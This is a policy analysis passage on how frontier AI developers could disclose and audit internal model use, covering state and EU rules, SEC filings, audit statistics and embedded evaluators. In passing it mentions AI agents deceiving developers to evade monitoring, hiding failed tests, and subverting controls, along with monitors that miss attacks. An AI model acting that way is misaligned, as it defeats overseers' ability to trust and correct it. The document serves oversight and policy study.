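- **How internal models' capabilities differ from public models' in the areas that matter.** Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety policies already cover internal models that go well beyond the public ones.
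- **What safety measures surround internal models.** Developers have begun to describe these publicly, and more detail could help outsiders find improvements.
- **What proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.** Undetected errors or sabotage could affect later models, and the overall proportion costs little to share. If developers later added the defects they found, Charnock and colleagues think those might belong in private reports.

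This list is easy for a developer to adopt, but three of the four disclosures are mainly descriptions. A company could repeat the same paragraph about its safety measures every quarter while its agents took over much more of the research. The share of changes that experts review would be more informative because readers could compare it over time.

Until the risks are clearer, the framework also lets developers decide what to publish. A developer with an embarrassing review rate could therefore withhold it by calling it confidential.

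### The case for publishing most of it

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that developers should publish much more. Its list includes how they divide compute between tasks, how often people review AI's work, how much each source of improvement contributes to progress, and the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones.

IFP argues that most or all leading developers in the US and China probably already know the industry's general technical information, so publishing it would hardly change the balance between them. IFP also points out that developers used to be more open. OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to its compute, data and design, in 2022.

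IFP accepts that figures on individual companies may be commercially sensitive, but argues for publishing them because the public interest in automated AI R&D outweighs that concern. Governments and the public can't prepare for faster AI progress if they don't know how close companies are to it.

Outsiders can't easily test the argument about the industry, since it depends on what rivals know. Past openness isn't conclusive evidence either, because developers now have much more money at stake. The argument about individual companies is persuasive for figures that show how much AI does without revealing methods. For example, a rival who knew the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments still wouldn't know what any of the experiments were.

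The breakdown of what caused faster progress is the hardest figure to judge. IFP wants developers to publish it, but Anthropic did not disclose exactly what was driving its speed-up. IFP makes an exception for some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially those that companies outside the US don't know, and Anthropic could argue that much of what it withheld qualifies.

IFP doesn't want the law to require developers to publish these figures. It would reserve legal requirements for matters such as risk management and incidents, and rely on employees and industry bodies to create a habit of openness. Without a legal requirement, the first developer to publish helps its rivals and gets nothing in return. If developers agreed to publish on the same day, each would also learn about the others.

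### Between full release and silence

A developer can publish part of the information in a figure in several ways.

A developer could delay publishing a figure rather than withhold it permanently, since information about a training run is less useful to rivals once the model is on sale. But delay also makes a figure less useful as a warning. If the share of a developer's inference used internally doubled every six months, a figure published a year late would be a quarter of the current one.

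A range hides the exact figure but can still show roughly how large it is. Vague wording can mislead when a figure is close to an important threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 would have hidden the exact estimate without suggesting that it was safely below the threshold.

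**Index numbers.** A company can set the first value in a series to 100 and publish later values relative to it:

$$I_t = 100 \times \frac{x_t}{x_0}$$

If internal inference rises from 10 units to 40, the index rises from 100 to 400. Readers see the growth but can't tell whether the starting amount of compute was large or trivial. But if someone leaks the real amount for one month, anyone can calculate the others. METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before similarly gives a relative change.

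Codenames can also hide a model's identity while leaving a trend visible. The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment called recent unreleased models "Model 2", "Model 3" and "Model 4" instead of using Anthropic's internal names, and gave the months when their training finished.

A company can publish a report's conclusions, remove sensitive passages and mark where they were. This lets an outside reviewer judge whether each removal was reasonable. Evidence that the company leaves out from the start can escape this check. For example, METR (2026) didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave unpublished evidence out of its February report on automated R&D.

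Several developers can give their figures to a trusted body that publishes only the combined total. If four developers together record 60 subversion incidents, customers can compare that total with earlier ones to see whether incidents are increasing, without learning which developer had the most. This also protects careless developers from scrutiny, and totals for so few companies have other weaknesses.

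### One figure for two audiences

A regulator and the public could get different versions of the internal inference share. For example, a developer's monthly shares over a year might be 12%, 12%, 13%, 13%, 14%, 22%, 23%, 24%, 25%, 26%, 27% and 29%.

The regulator gets the exact internal share of inference every month, along with the amounts of internal and external inference. It can see the jump from 14% to 22% in June and check whether the developer's staff used more inference or its customers used less. If staff used more, the regulator can ask why in July, and might learn that they had started using a powerful unreleased model.

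A rival with the monthly figures could guess when that model was ready. It could also estimate the developer's internal compute. If it knew that customers' inference used about 400 units in the year, and that the internal share *s* was 20%, internal inference would be

$$400 \times \frac{s}{1-s} = 400 \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 100 \text{ units}$$

The public gets a yearly range instead. If total inference was the same every month, the share for the year was 20%. The developer announces that it was between 15% and 25%, so the rival can estimate only that internal inference was between 71 and 133 units, and it can't see the jump in June. The public still learns that the developer uses a substantial part of its inference itself.

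The drawback is that the public doesn't learn that the share had reached 29% by December. The developer should set its ranges in advance, for example 15% to 25% and 25% to 40%. Otherwise it could hide an increase by choosing a wider range.

An agreed threshold for disclosure would shorten the delay. If the developer had to tell the public whenever the share stayed above 25% for three months, it would have to do so after December's figure, whereas it might not publish the yearly range until March.

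### Who should get which figure

Developers could reasonably share each exact figure as widely as they can without much risk of harm, and publish less detailed versions of the figures they withhold from the public.

| Figure | Exact figure goes to | Public version | Reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys of AI use | Public | The same | The answers are of little use to rivals | No |
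| Benchmark gap between internal and public models | Public | The same | It shows how far public evidence trails the best models | No |
| Share of training-process changes that experts review | Public | The same | It shows oversight without revealing methods | No |
| Capital share | Regulators | Range | It reveals how the developer divides its spending | No |
| Internal inference share | Regulators, monthly | Yearly range | Exact figures reveal resources and timing | Yes: IFP would publish companies' compute breakdowns, while Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports |
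| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Regulators | Industry-wide total | It reveals strategy | No |
| Subversion incidents | Regulators | Number and severity, with details after repair | Details could help attackers | Yes: IFP would publish incidents, while Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports |
| Kinds of attack that monitors miss | Auditors | Average detection rate | A breakdown would show attackers what to try | No |
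| Causes of faster progress | Auditors | AI's approximate share of the speed-up | Details could help rivals go faster | Yes: IFP would publish a breakdown, while Anthropic redacted the details |

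## What must companies tell regulators about internal use?

California, New York and the EU all expect developers to report on the risks of internal deployment, mostly in confidence, but let them decide which usage figures, if any, to include. Investors have sometimes learned more. For example, Anthropic's most definite public statement about how much AI is speeding up its research came in a stock-market filing.

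### California's confidential summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties on internal use apply only to large developers, which BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about nine times that much. A start-up could train an equally powerful model with its investors' money and not have to send the state internal-use summaries until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

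A large developer must publish a framework on its website that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the framework must cover how the company governs internal use and how it secures unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to ZwillGen, another law firm, the company may redact its published documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

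The framework mainly describes what a developer plans to do. A developer could promise that a committee will approve every powerful model before staff use it, and the public still wouldn't know how many models the committee had approved or how staff used them.

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must also publish a report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, but only before they release or modify it. Keeping a model inside the company does not trigger this report, as was the case for Anthropic's three unreleased models in early November.

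For such models, California relies mostly on private summaries. The California Legislature requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule.

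California's public-records law normally lets people request documents that state agencies hold. SB 53 exempts reports of internal-use assessments and critical safety incidents from that law, according to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation. A journalist would therefore have no right to see a developer's latest assessment summary.

The summaries cover any internal use of a developer's frontier models, including models that customers can buy. This is broader than Delaney and colleagues' rule, which excludes employees' use of the ordinary commercial version.

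The summaries only have to assess catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Automating AI research isn't on the list, so it matters under the law only if it makes one of those incidents more likely.

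A developer could therefore report accurately every quarter and still leave out an important trend. Suppose experts review 95% of the changes to its training code in January and 40% in December. If the company concludes each quarter that the risk of catastrophe is very low, it can send four summaries with that conclusion, and the office will learn about the drop in expert review only if the company mentions it.

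SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. These reports would cover far fewer events than the count of subversion incidents that Chan and colleagues propose, which includes failed attempts. Under the law, a model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so an agent that hid its failed tests 200 times in a month might produce no reports.

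The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in an average of $1 million every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Being found to have misled the state would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers have no obligations under it. It will require confidential summaries that correspond to California's. Its deadline for reporting a safety incident is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's. A developer that operates in both states could presumably base both sets of summaries on one assessment.

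Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits starting in 2028. For internal use, an audit could matter more than another summary, because an auditor may look at the records a company bases its conclusions on.

President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that stopped following it would face political pressure but no penalty.

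### What the EU can ask for

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice gives developers of the riskiest ones a way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. For each of the riskiest models, signatories send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Measure 7.1 of the code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring disclosure about the automation of AI research. The report must describe how the developer has used and expects to use the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). But the description needn't include numbers. A company could truthfully write that its researchers use the model to write and review training code whether the model did 5% of that work or 95%.

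Timing also weakens the measure. The report is due when a developer puts a model on the EU market, and the act largely excludes earlier research and development. It is debatable how far the act applies to a powerful model that a company never sells. If a company does release a model, its report should cover what staff did with it before release, but by then they may have been using it for months.

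The AI Office can ask for more than the report contains. Article 91 of the act lets the Commission request information it needs to check whether a developer is complying, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. These powers took effect in August 2026. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they receive.

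That may be the easiest existing way to get regular figures on internal use. The AI Office could ask a developer for its internal inference share without waiting for a new law, if it could explain why it needed the figure. But it would have to know enough about the company to ask the right question, and a developer that doesn't calculate the share might reply with something less useful.

### Assessments of risk, without a measure of use

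| Rule | What the developer provides | Who receives it | How often | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework | How it manages catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The public | Reviewed every year | Public, with redactions |
| SB 53: summaries | Conclusions of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Confidential and exempt from public-records requests |
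| RAISE Act: summaries | Corresponding assessments | New York State | Periodically, from 2027 | Confidential |
| EU Code, Measure 7.1 | How it has used a model, including to develop other models | AI Office | At release, with later updates | Officials must protect confidential information |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Information needed to check compliance | European Commission | On request | Officials must protect confidential information |

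None of these rules appears to require any particular usage metric, such as how compute is split between internal and external inference or the share of work at each automation level. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments, and they found no standard procedure for reporting on them.

Lawmakers have a reasonable case for leaving metrics out. A figure that is informative in 2026 may mean little in 2028. If New York had required developers to report the share of their code that AI writes, they might all soon report 95% or more, and the figure would no longer distinguish them. A developer could also concentrate on improving the one number the law requires. Requiring a risk assessment instead gives the job of working out what is dangerous to the company, which knows its own systems best.

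The drawback is that nobody else can compare the results. Two developers might both write that staff use AI widely and that people review important changes, even if people review nine in ten changes at one company and one in ten at the other. A regulator with both summaries couldn't tell which company was which. If the second company's review rate had fallen from nine in ten to one in ten over the year, its summaries wouldn't have to show the drop.

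Officials could get the benefits of both approaches by requiring a few figures alongside each assessment and revising the list every year. Companies could explain why a figure was misleading, but they would still have to report it.

### A fuller internal-use report

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, has proposed a standard for the reports. Delaney and colleagues designed it so that a developer's safety team could write one report instead of three to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. They wrote it mainly for those teams, but also for regulators and auditors who want to know what good reporting looks like.

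In their model, internal use causes harm only when three risk factors are present together, along with at least one of two threat vectors, one of which is an insider who misuses a model. A developer can therefore argue that a model is safe by showing that any one factor is absent. For instance, an agent inclined to sabotage a training run needs both the skill and the access to do it. If the company can't show that the agent lacks the skill, it has to show that the agent can't get the access.

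Delaney and colleagues list indicators for each combination of vector and factor, so a company that concludes the risk is low also gives regulators evidence they can question. The company's report can generally focus on its most capable or riskiest internal model, which saves work but could leave out a weaker model that staff use much more. Delaney and colleagues intend the indicators on insider threats mainly for regulators. A public list of which employees could misuse a model, and how, would help anyone who wanted to recruit one of them.

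The larger change is in timing, since a developer would write a new report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would include an argument that the model is safe to deploy. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

A quarterly schedule can miss a period like that completely. If a developer sends its summary on 31 March, gives staff a new model on 5 April and announces it on 17 May, the state wouldn't learn about the internal deployment until the next summary is due on 30 June, six weeks after the announcement. If the developer instead had to report when it deployed the model internally, the safety argument would exist on 5 April.

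But a rule triggered only by new models would miss changes in how a company uses an existing one. A company might keep the same model all year but let it run for days instead of minutes, or stop having people review the code it writes. Either change arguably makes the deployment riskier, but neither would trigger a report. Developers would also have to decide what counts as "substantially" more capable, and a company in a hurry could decide that each of five small upgrades fell short. Keeping the quarterly summaries as well would limit both problems.

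### What investors get to see

A company that sells shares to the US public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and describe the main risks of investing. Investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates or omits something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts decide whether a possible event is material by considering how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

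This can make even an uncertain claim about AI research material to investors. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic's proposed share price would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion. If there were a 10% chance that faster progress would force a pause, and the pause would reduce that value by 5%, shareholders' expected loss would be about $5 billion.

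Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026, published a version on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The October version devoted 93 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these risks include models passing on their flaws to the models they help build, which Anthropic said could be "difficult to detect or remediate". The company also said models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

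According to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, Anthropic also said in the October filing that much of its evidence on how AI is accelerating its research comes from lagging indicators. It said it had limited ability to measure or forecast the pace, including any acceleration due to its newest or unreleased models.

In the first amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the second amendment, made about a week later on 10 November, in which Anthropic said that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and that it had not based this on what it had observed from current ones.

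A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. The threshold allows for this because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic can reach it by observing *or expecting* the doubled pace. This version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

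The filing supports Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it relies on a forecast, not a finding that the company's progress has already doubled. It's a little odd for Anthropic to rely on a forecast two weeks after telling investors that its ability to forecast was limited. Caution could explain this, because a company that can't tell whether it is above a safety threshold is usually safer acting as though it is.

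METR's assessment came out between the two amendments and may have influenced the change. Lawyers may also have influenced it, because a company that believes it has met a threshold has good reason to stop writing that it "may" meet it. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that presented a risk as hypothetical after the company had discovered a related security problem.

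SEC staff can also push for fuller disclosure during the confidential review. According to the National Law Review, staff may ask a company to support its claims or say more about its risks, and companies often revise their filings in response. Outsiders can look for these revisions later because a company must make its confidential drafts public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Comparing the drafts can't prove why a passage changed, since a company may also revise a draft because its business has changed.

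The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has not judged the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus, so the filing is not evidence that anyone at the SEC checked the claim about acceleration. The pressure to be accurate comes mainly from the risk of lawsuits.

Investors also got much more precise information about sales than about research. The filing defines "run-rate revenue", an estimate of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its current pace, as

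$$R = 13 \times F_{28} + 12 \times M$$

Here $F_{28}$ is what customers paid for their use over the last 28 days, and $M$ is monthly subscription fees. If customers paid $4 billion for use in 28 days and subscriptions brought in $0.5 billion a month, the run rate would be $58 billion. Anthropic had not yet filled in its October figure on 2 November, but readers knew how the company would calculate it. The statements about the acceleration threshold included no comparable formula.

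Disclosures about compute show the same imbalance. Observer reports that the November filing disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. These figures don't separate the compute that will serve customers from the compute Anthropic will use itself. Ordinary accounts can help a little, because companies usually record the cost of serving customers separately from R&D, but the R&D line would still combine training runs, experiments and the inference that staff use.

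Securities law also covers only some developers. A private company that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to file a registration statement, even if its models are as capable as a listed company's. For a listed company, materiality depends partly on its size. If the pace of AI research doubled, that could be the most important fact about Anthropic, whose business is its models. Lawyers at Alphabet, which also has a huge advertising business, might more easily conclude that the same change wasn't yet material.

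## How can auditors and regulators check figures that the public does not see?

A figure on internal use can be wrong because records are missing, records are in the wrong category, or the calculation contains a mistake. An auditor needs different access to find each kind of error.

The calculation is the easiest part to check. If a developer reports that 20% of its inference is for its own use, an auditor can apply the stated method to the table of computing jobs behind the figure and see whether the result is 20%. The table can leave out prompts and project names, so the developer risks little by sharing it.

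To check the classification, the auditor has to find out what the jobs were. A job labelled as customer traffic might come from an employee using the commercial product to write training code. The auditor needs the logs for a sample of jobs and may have to ask the people who ran them.

Completeness is the hardest to check, because a sample of the developer's records can't include records that are missing. The auditor has to compare the records with some other source, which for compute could be the number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the job records account for 66 million of them, with 8 million for internal inference, 32 million for customers' inference and 26 million for training and experiments. Internal use would then be 20% of recorded inference. The other 6 million chip-hours could be idle time, repairs or missing jobs. If they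 were all internal inference, the internal share would be 30%, and if they were all customers' inference, it would be 17%. The auditor can therefore calculate how far off the 20% could be before anyone explains the gap. She would need the developer's chip purchases, its bills from cloud companies and the scheduling records for every cluster. Electricity bills would be a further check because another company issues them.

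Nobody has an equivalent of a chip count for research tasks, so an auditor could pick researchers and weeks at random, ask what each person was working on, and check whether that work appears on the developer's list.

### Auditing an automation figure

Suppose a developer has a list of 15,000 tasks and reports that AI leads 26% of them, which is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. An auditor draws 400 tasks at random, reads the original records and rates each task without seeing the developer's rating. She puts 104 of them, or 26%, at AL4. The 95% margin of error is

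$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{400}} \approx 0.043$$

or about 4 points either way, so the true share on the list is probably between 22% and 30%. She would have to rate 1,600 tasks to halve the margin. The calculation also assumes that every task counts equally. If the developer weights tasks by hours, the auditor has to use the same weights, or she will be checking a different figure.

She can learn more by comparing the ratings task by task. Suppose the developer had put 104 of the 400 tasks at AL4, and the auditor moves 20 of them down and 4 others up. Her own total is 88, or 22%, with a margin of 4.1 points. Since that range just reaches 26%, the totals alone don't show that the developer was wrong. But the margin on the *difference* between two sets of ratings is smaller, because it depends on the tasks they disagree about. If *b* tasks move down and *c* move up in a sample of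 *n*, it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.024$$

The developer has therefore overstated the share by 4 points, give or take 2.4, which is unlikely to be chance.

Matching totals can also hide errors. If the auditor moved 20 tasks down and 20 up, she would still get 26%, even though she had disagreed with the developer about one task in ten.

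Rating more tasks doesn't help if the list is incomplete. Suppose an auditor rates all 15,000 tasks on a list and finds that AI led 3,900 of them, or 26%. If researchers also did 3,000 tasks that left no written record, and AI led none of those, the true share is 3,900 of 18,000, or 22%.

A biased rating rule is just as hard to detect this way. If the developer's rule rates a task AL4 whenever an agent wrote the first draft, even if a person then rewrote half of it, an auditor who applies the rule correctly will repeat the bias. She should instead write her own rule from the published definition of the level, and ask the people who did the tasks how much of the agent's draft they had to change.

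An auditor also can't confirm a trend by checking one month's figure. To check a rise like the one in Anthropic's index, they would have to rate a sample from each month using the same rule.

### Four levels of assurance

How much of this an auditor can do depends on time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a developer. The levels are meant for claims about safety and security, but they also fit usage figures fairly well.

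| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor could establish about a usage figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Models through an API, written statements, some key staff | The developer's calculation follows from the data it supplied |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, compute records, decision records, staff in several departments | The classification is sound in the areas sampled, and the total roughly fits the compute records |
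| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, all relevant staff, detailed compute accounts | No large block of use is missing, unless the deception is very sophisticated |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | The figure holds even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor |

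At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells her. The audit also reveals little about internal deployment, because it covers one particular system. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself, and can catch carelessness or a company selecting its most favourable results. She still has to assume that the areas she didn't sample resemble the ones she did, and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

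METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data were closest to AAL-2 in length and access, though METR was estimating a speed-up rather than auditing a published figure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

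They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. This matters a lot for a figure that changes as fast as Anthropic's index, because a yearly audit could be badly out of date before the next one. Auditors could review slow-changing things such as governance yearly, while automated checks monitor compute use continuously.

### The embedded evaluators promised in September

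In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The White House accord later that month also called for outside evaluation, but Reuters reports that it didn't specify how the reviews should work.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access that would let evaluators watch models in training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. If Faculty gets this access in practice, it would be enough to check all three parts of a usage figure. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for access, reporting or funding.

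According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, while nonprofits would use their own money for the pilots they were discussing with Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture seems to fail that test, and a critical report could cost it much more than the evaluation contract.

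Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. Faculty is presumably one of the new firms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

**OpenAI.** On 16 November the company announced pilots with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

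- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, including during internal use.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).
- **Transluce**, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
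- **Goodfire**, which specialises in interpretability, will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Assessors in the programme have less access than employees. They can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lack of access to Slack would be a serious problem for anyone auditing a figure like Anthropic's automation index, which drew partly on Slack messages.

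None of the four has the job of checking usage figures. Apollo comes closest, because its search for subversion during internal use could help check a company's own count of such incidents. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments either.

Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. But it can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that one team's agents aren't in the incident records and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but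 it needs other evidence before publishing the claim. According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to share any results on internal-only models with the public.

Apollo still got better terms than METR and Redwood Research had in an earlier pilot at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI-issued devices with someone from the company present on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose that it had, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

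OpenAI's pilots appear to have started before December, since the company wrote on 16 November that it "begins" the assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the same day, describes the work at OpenAI in the future tense, so full results from the four-month project are unlikely before March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* came out three days earlier, and its six-week pilot could end around the new year. It is less clear whether Faculty had started at Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish describes METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration as separate from the embedded programme, so that report doesn't count as the programme's first result.

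### Confidential industry totals

A regulator that has checked each developer's figure still has to decide what to publish. Even an industry-wide total, as Chan and colleagues suggest, can reveal the figures that went into it.

If two developers report a combined total of 60 subversion incidents, the one that had 12 can work out that the other had 48. With three developers and the same total, it can work out only that the other two had 48 together, though this still means neither had more than 48. If two of the three share their figures, they can calculate the third.

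Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish business statistics for an industry with only a few companies. They commonly use some combination of these rules:

- **Minimum number.** The office withholds a total with fewer than a set number of contributors, often three.
- **Dominance.** It withholds a total if the largest one or two contributors account for more than a set share of it.
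- **The p% rule.** It withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's figure to within *p* percent.

If $T$ is the total and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two largest figures, the p% rule withholds the total when

$$T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

Suppose four developers use 100, 60, 5 and 3 units of compute for internal inference, a total of 168. Four developers are enough to satisfy a minimum of three, but the second-largest can subtract its own 60 from the total and get 108, only 8% above the largest one's real figure. With *p* set at 10, the office would withhold the total. It would also withhold the total under a dominance rule with a limit of 85% for the largest two, because they account for 95%.

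The office also has to check the figures it publishes against each other. If it gives one total for all developers and another for American ones, and only one developer is foreign, anyone can find that developer's figure by subtraction. The office would then withhold one of the totals, even though either would be safe alone. It can also merge categories, round the figures or add small random errors.

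These rules would often prevent a regulator from publishing totals on frontier AI, because a few companies account for most of the activity. The regulator could instead publish how many developers exceed a threshold, such as "two of five use more than 25% of their inference internally". This count reveals much less about each company, unless none or all of them exceed the threshold.

### Adding up figures that nobody shares

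Developers might not want to give their exact figures even to a regulator. Secure joint computation lets them calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures. In one simple version, each developer splits its figure into random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.

| Company | Its figure | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
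| A | 12 | 40 | 7 | −35 |
| B | 30 | −15 | 25 | 20 |
| C | 18 | 11 | −22 | 29 |
| **Total** | **60** | **36** | **10** | **14** |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The three results, 36, 10 and 14, add up to 60, the correct total. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a single piece reveals nothing about the figure it came from.

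With this method, the developers don't need a body that everyone trusts with the raw figures. But company A can still subtract its 12 from the total to get the combined figure for the others, so the developers need the same rules on small groups as before.

The method also cannot show that the figures are true. If company A enters 2 instead of 12, the total is 50 and every step still works. The software can reject impossible entries, such as a share above 100%, but not plausible false ones. An auditor inside each developer could check its figure and sign it digitally, and the software could then accept only signed figures while still keeping them secret.

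Similar technology could help with the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested evaluation software that uses a sealed-off area of a chip to protect each side's secrets. So far the tests have involved only small systems that aren't in production. With a larger version, an auditor could run her own classifier over a developer's logs without reading them or showing the developer how the classifier works. She would still have to check that she had received all the logs.

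### Objections

**Auditors depend on the developer for access.** A developer that dislikes a report can choose another auditor next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even cooperative developers may not hand over everything at first. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

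Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, payment that doesn't come from the audited company, and a rule that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already do something similar. These measures would help, but a developer can still refuse a voluntary audit. Illinois's coming audit requirement will be harder to avoid.

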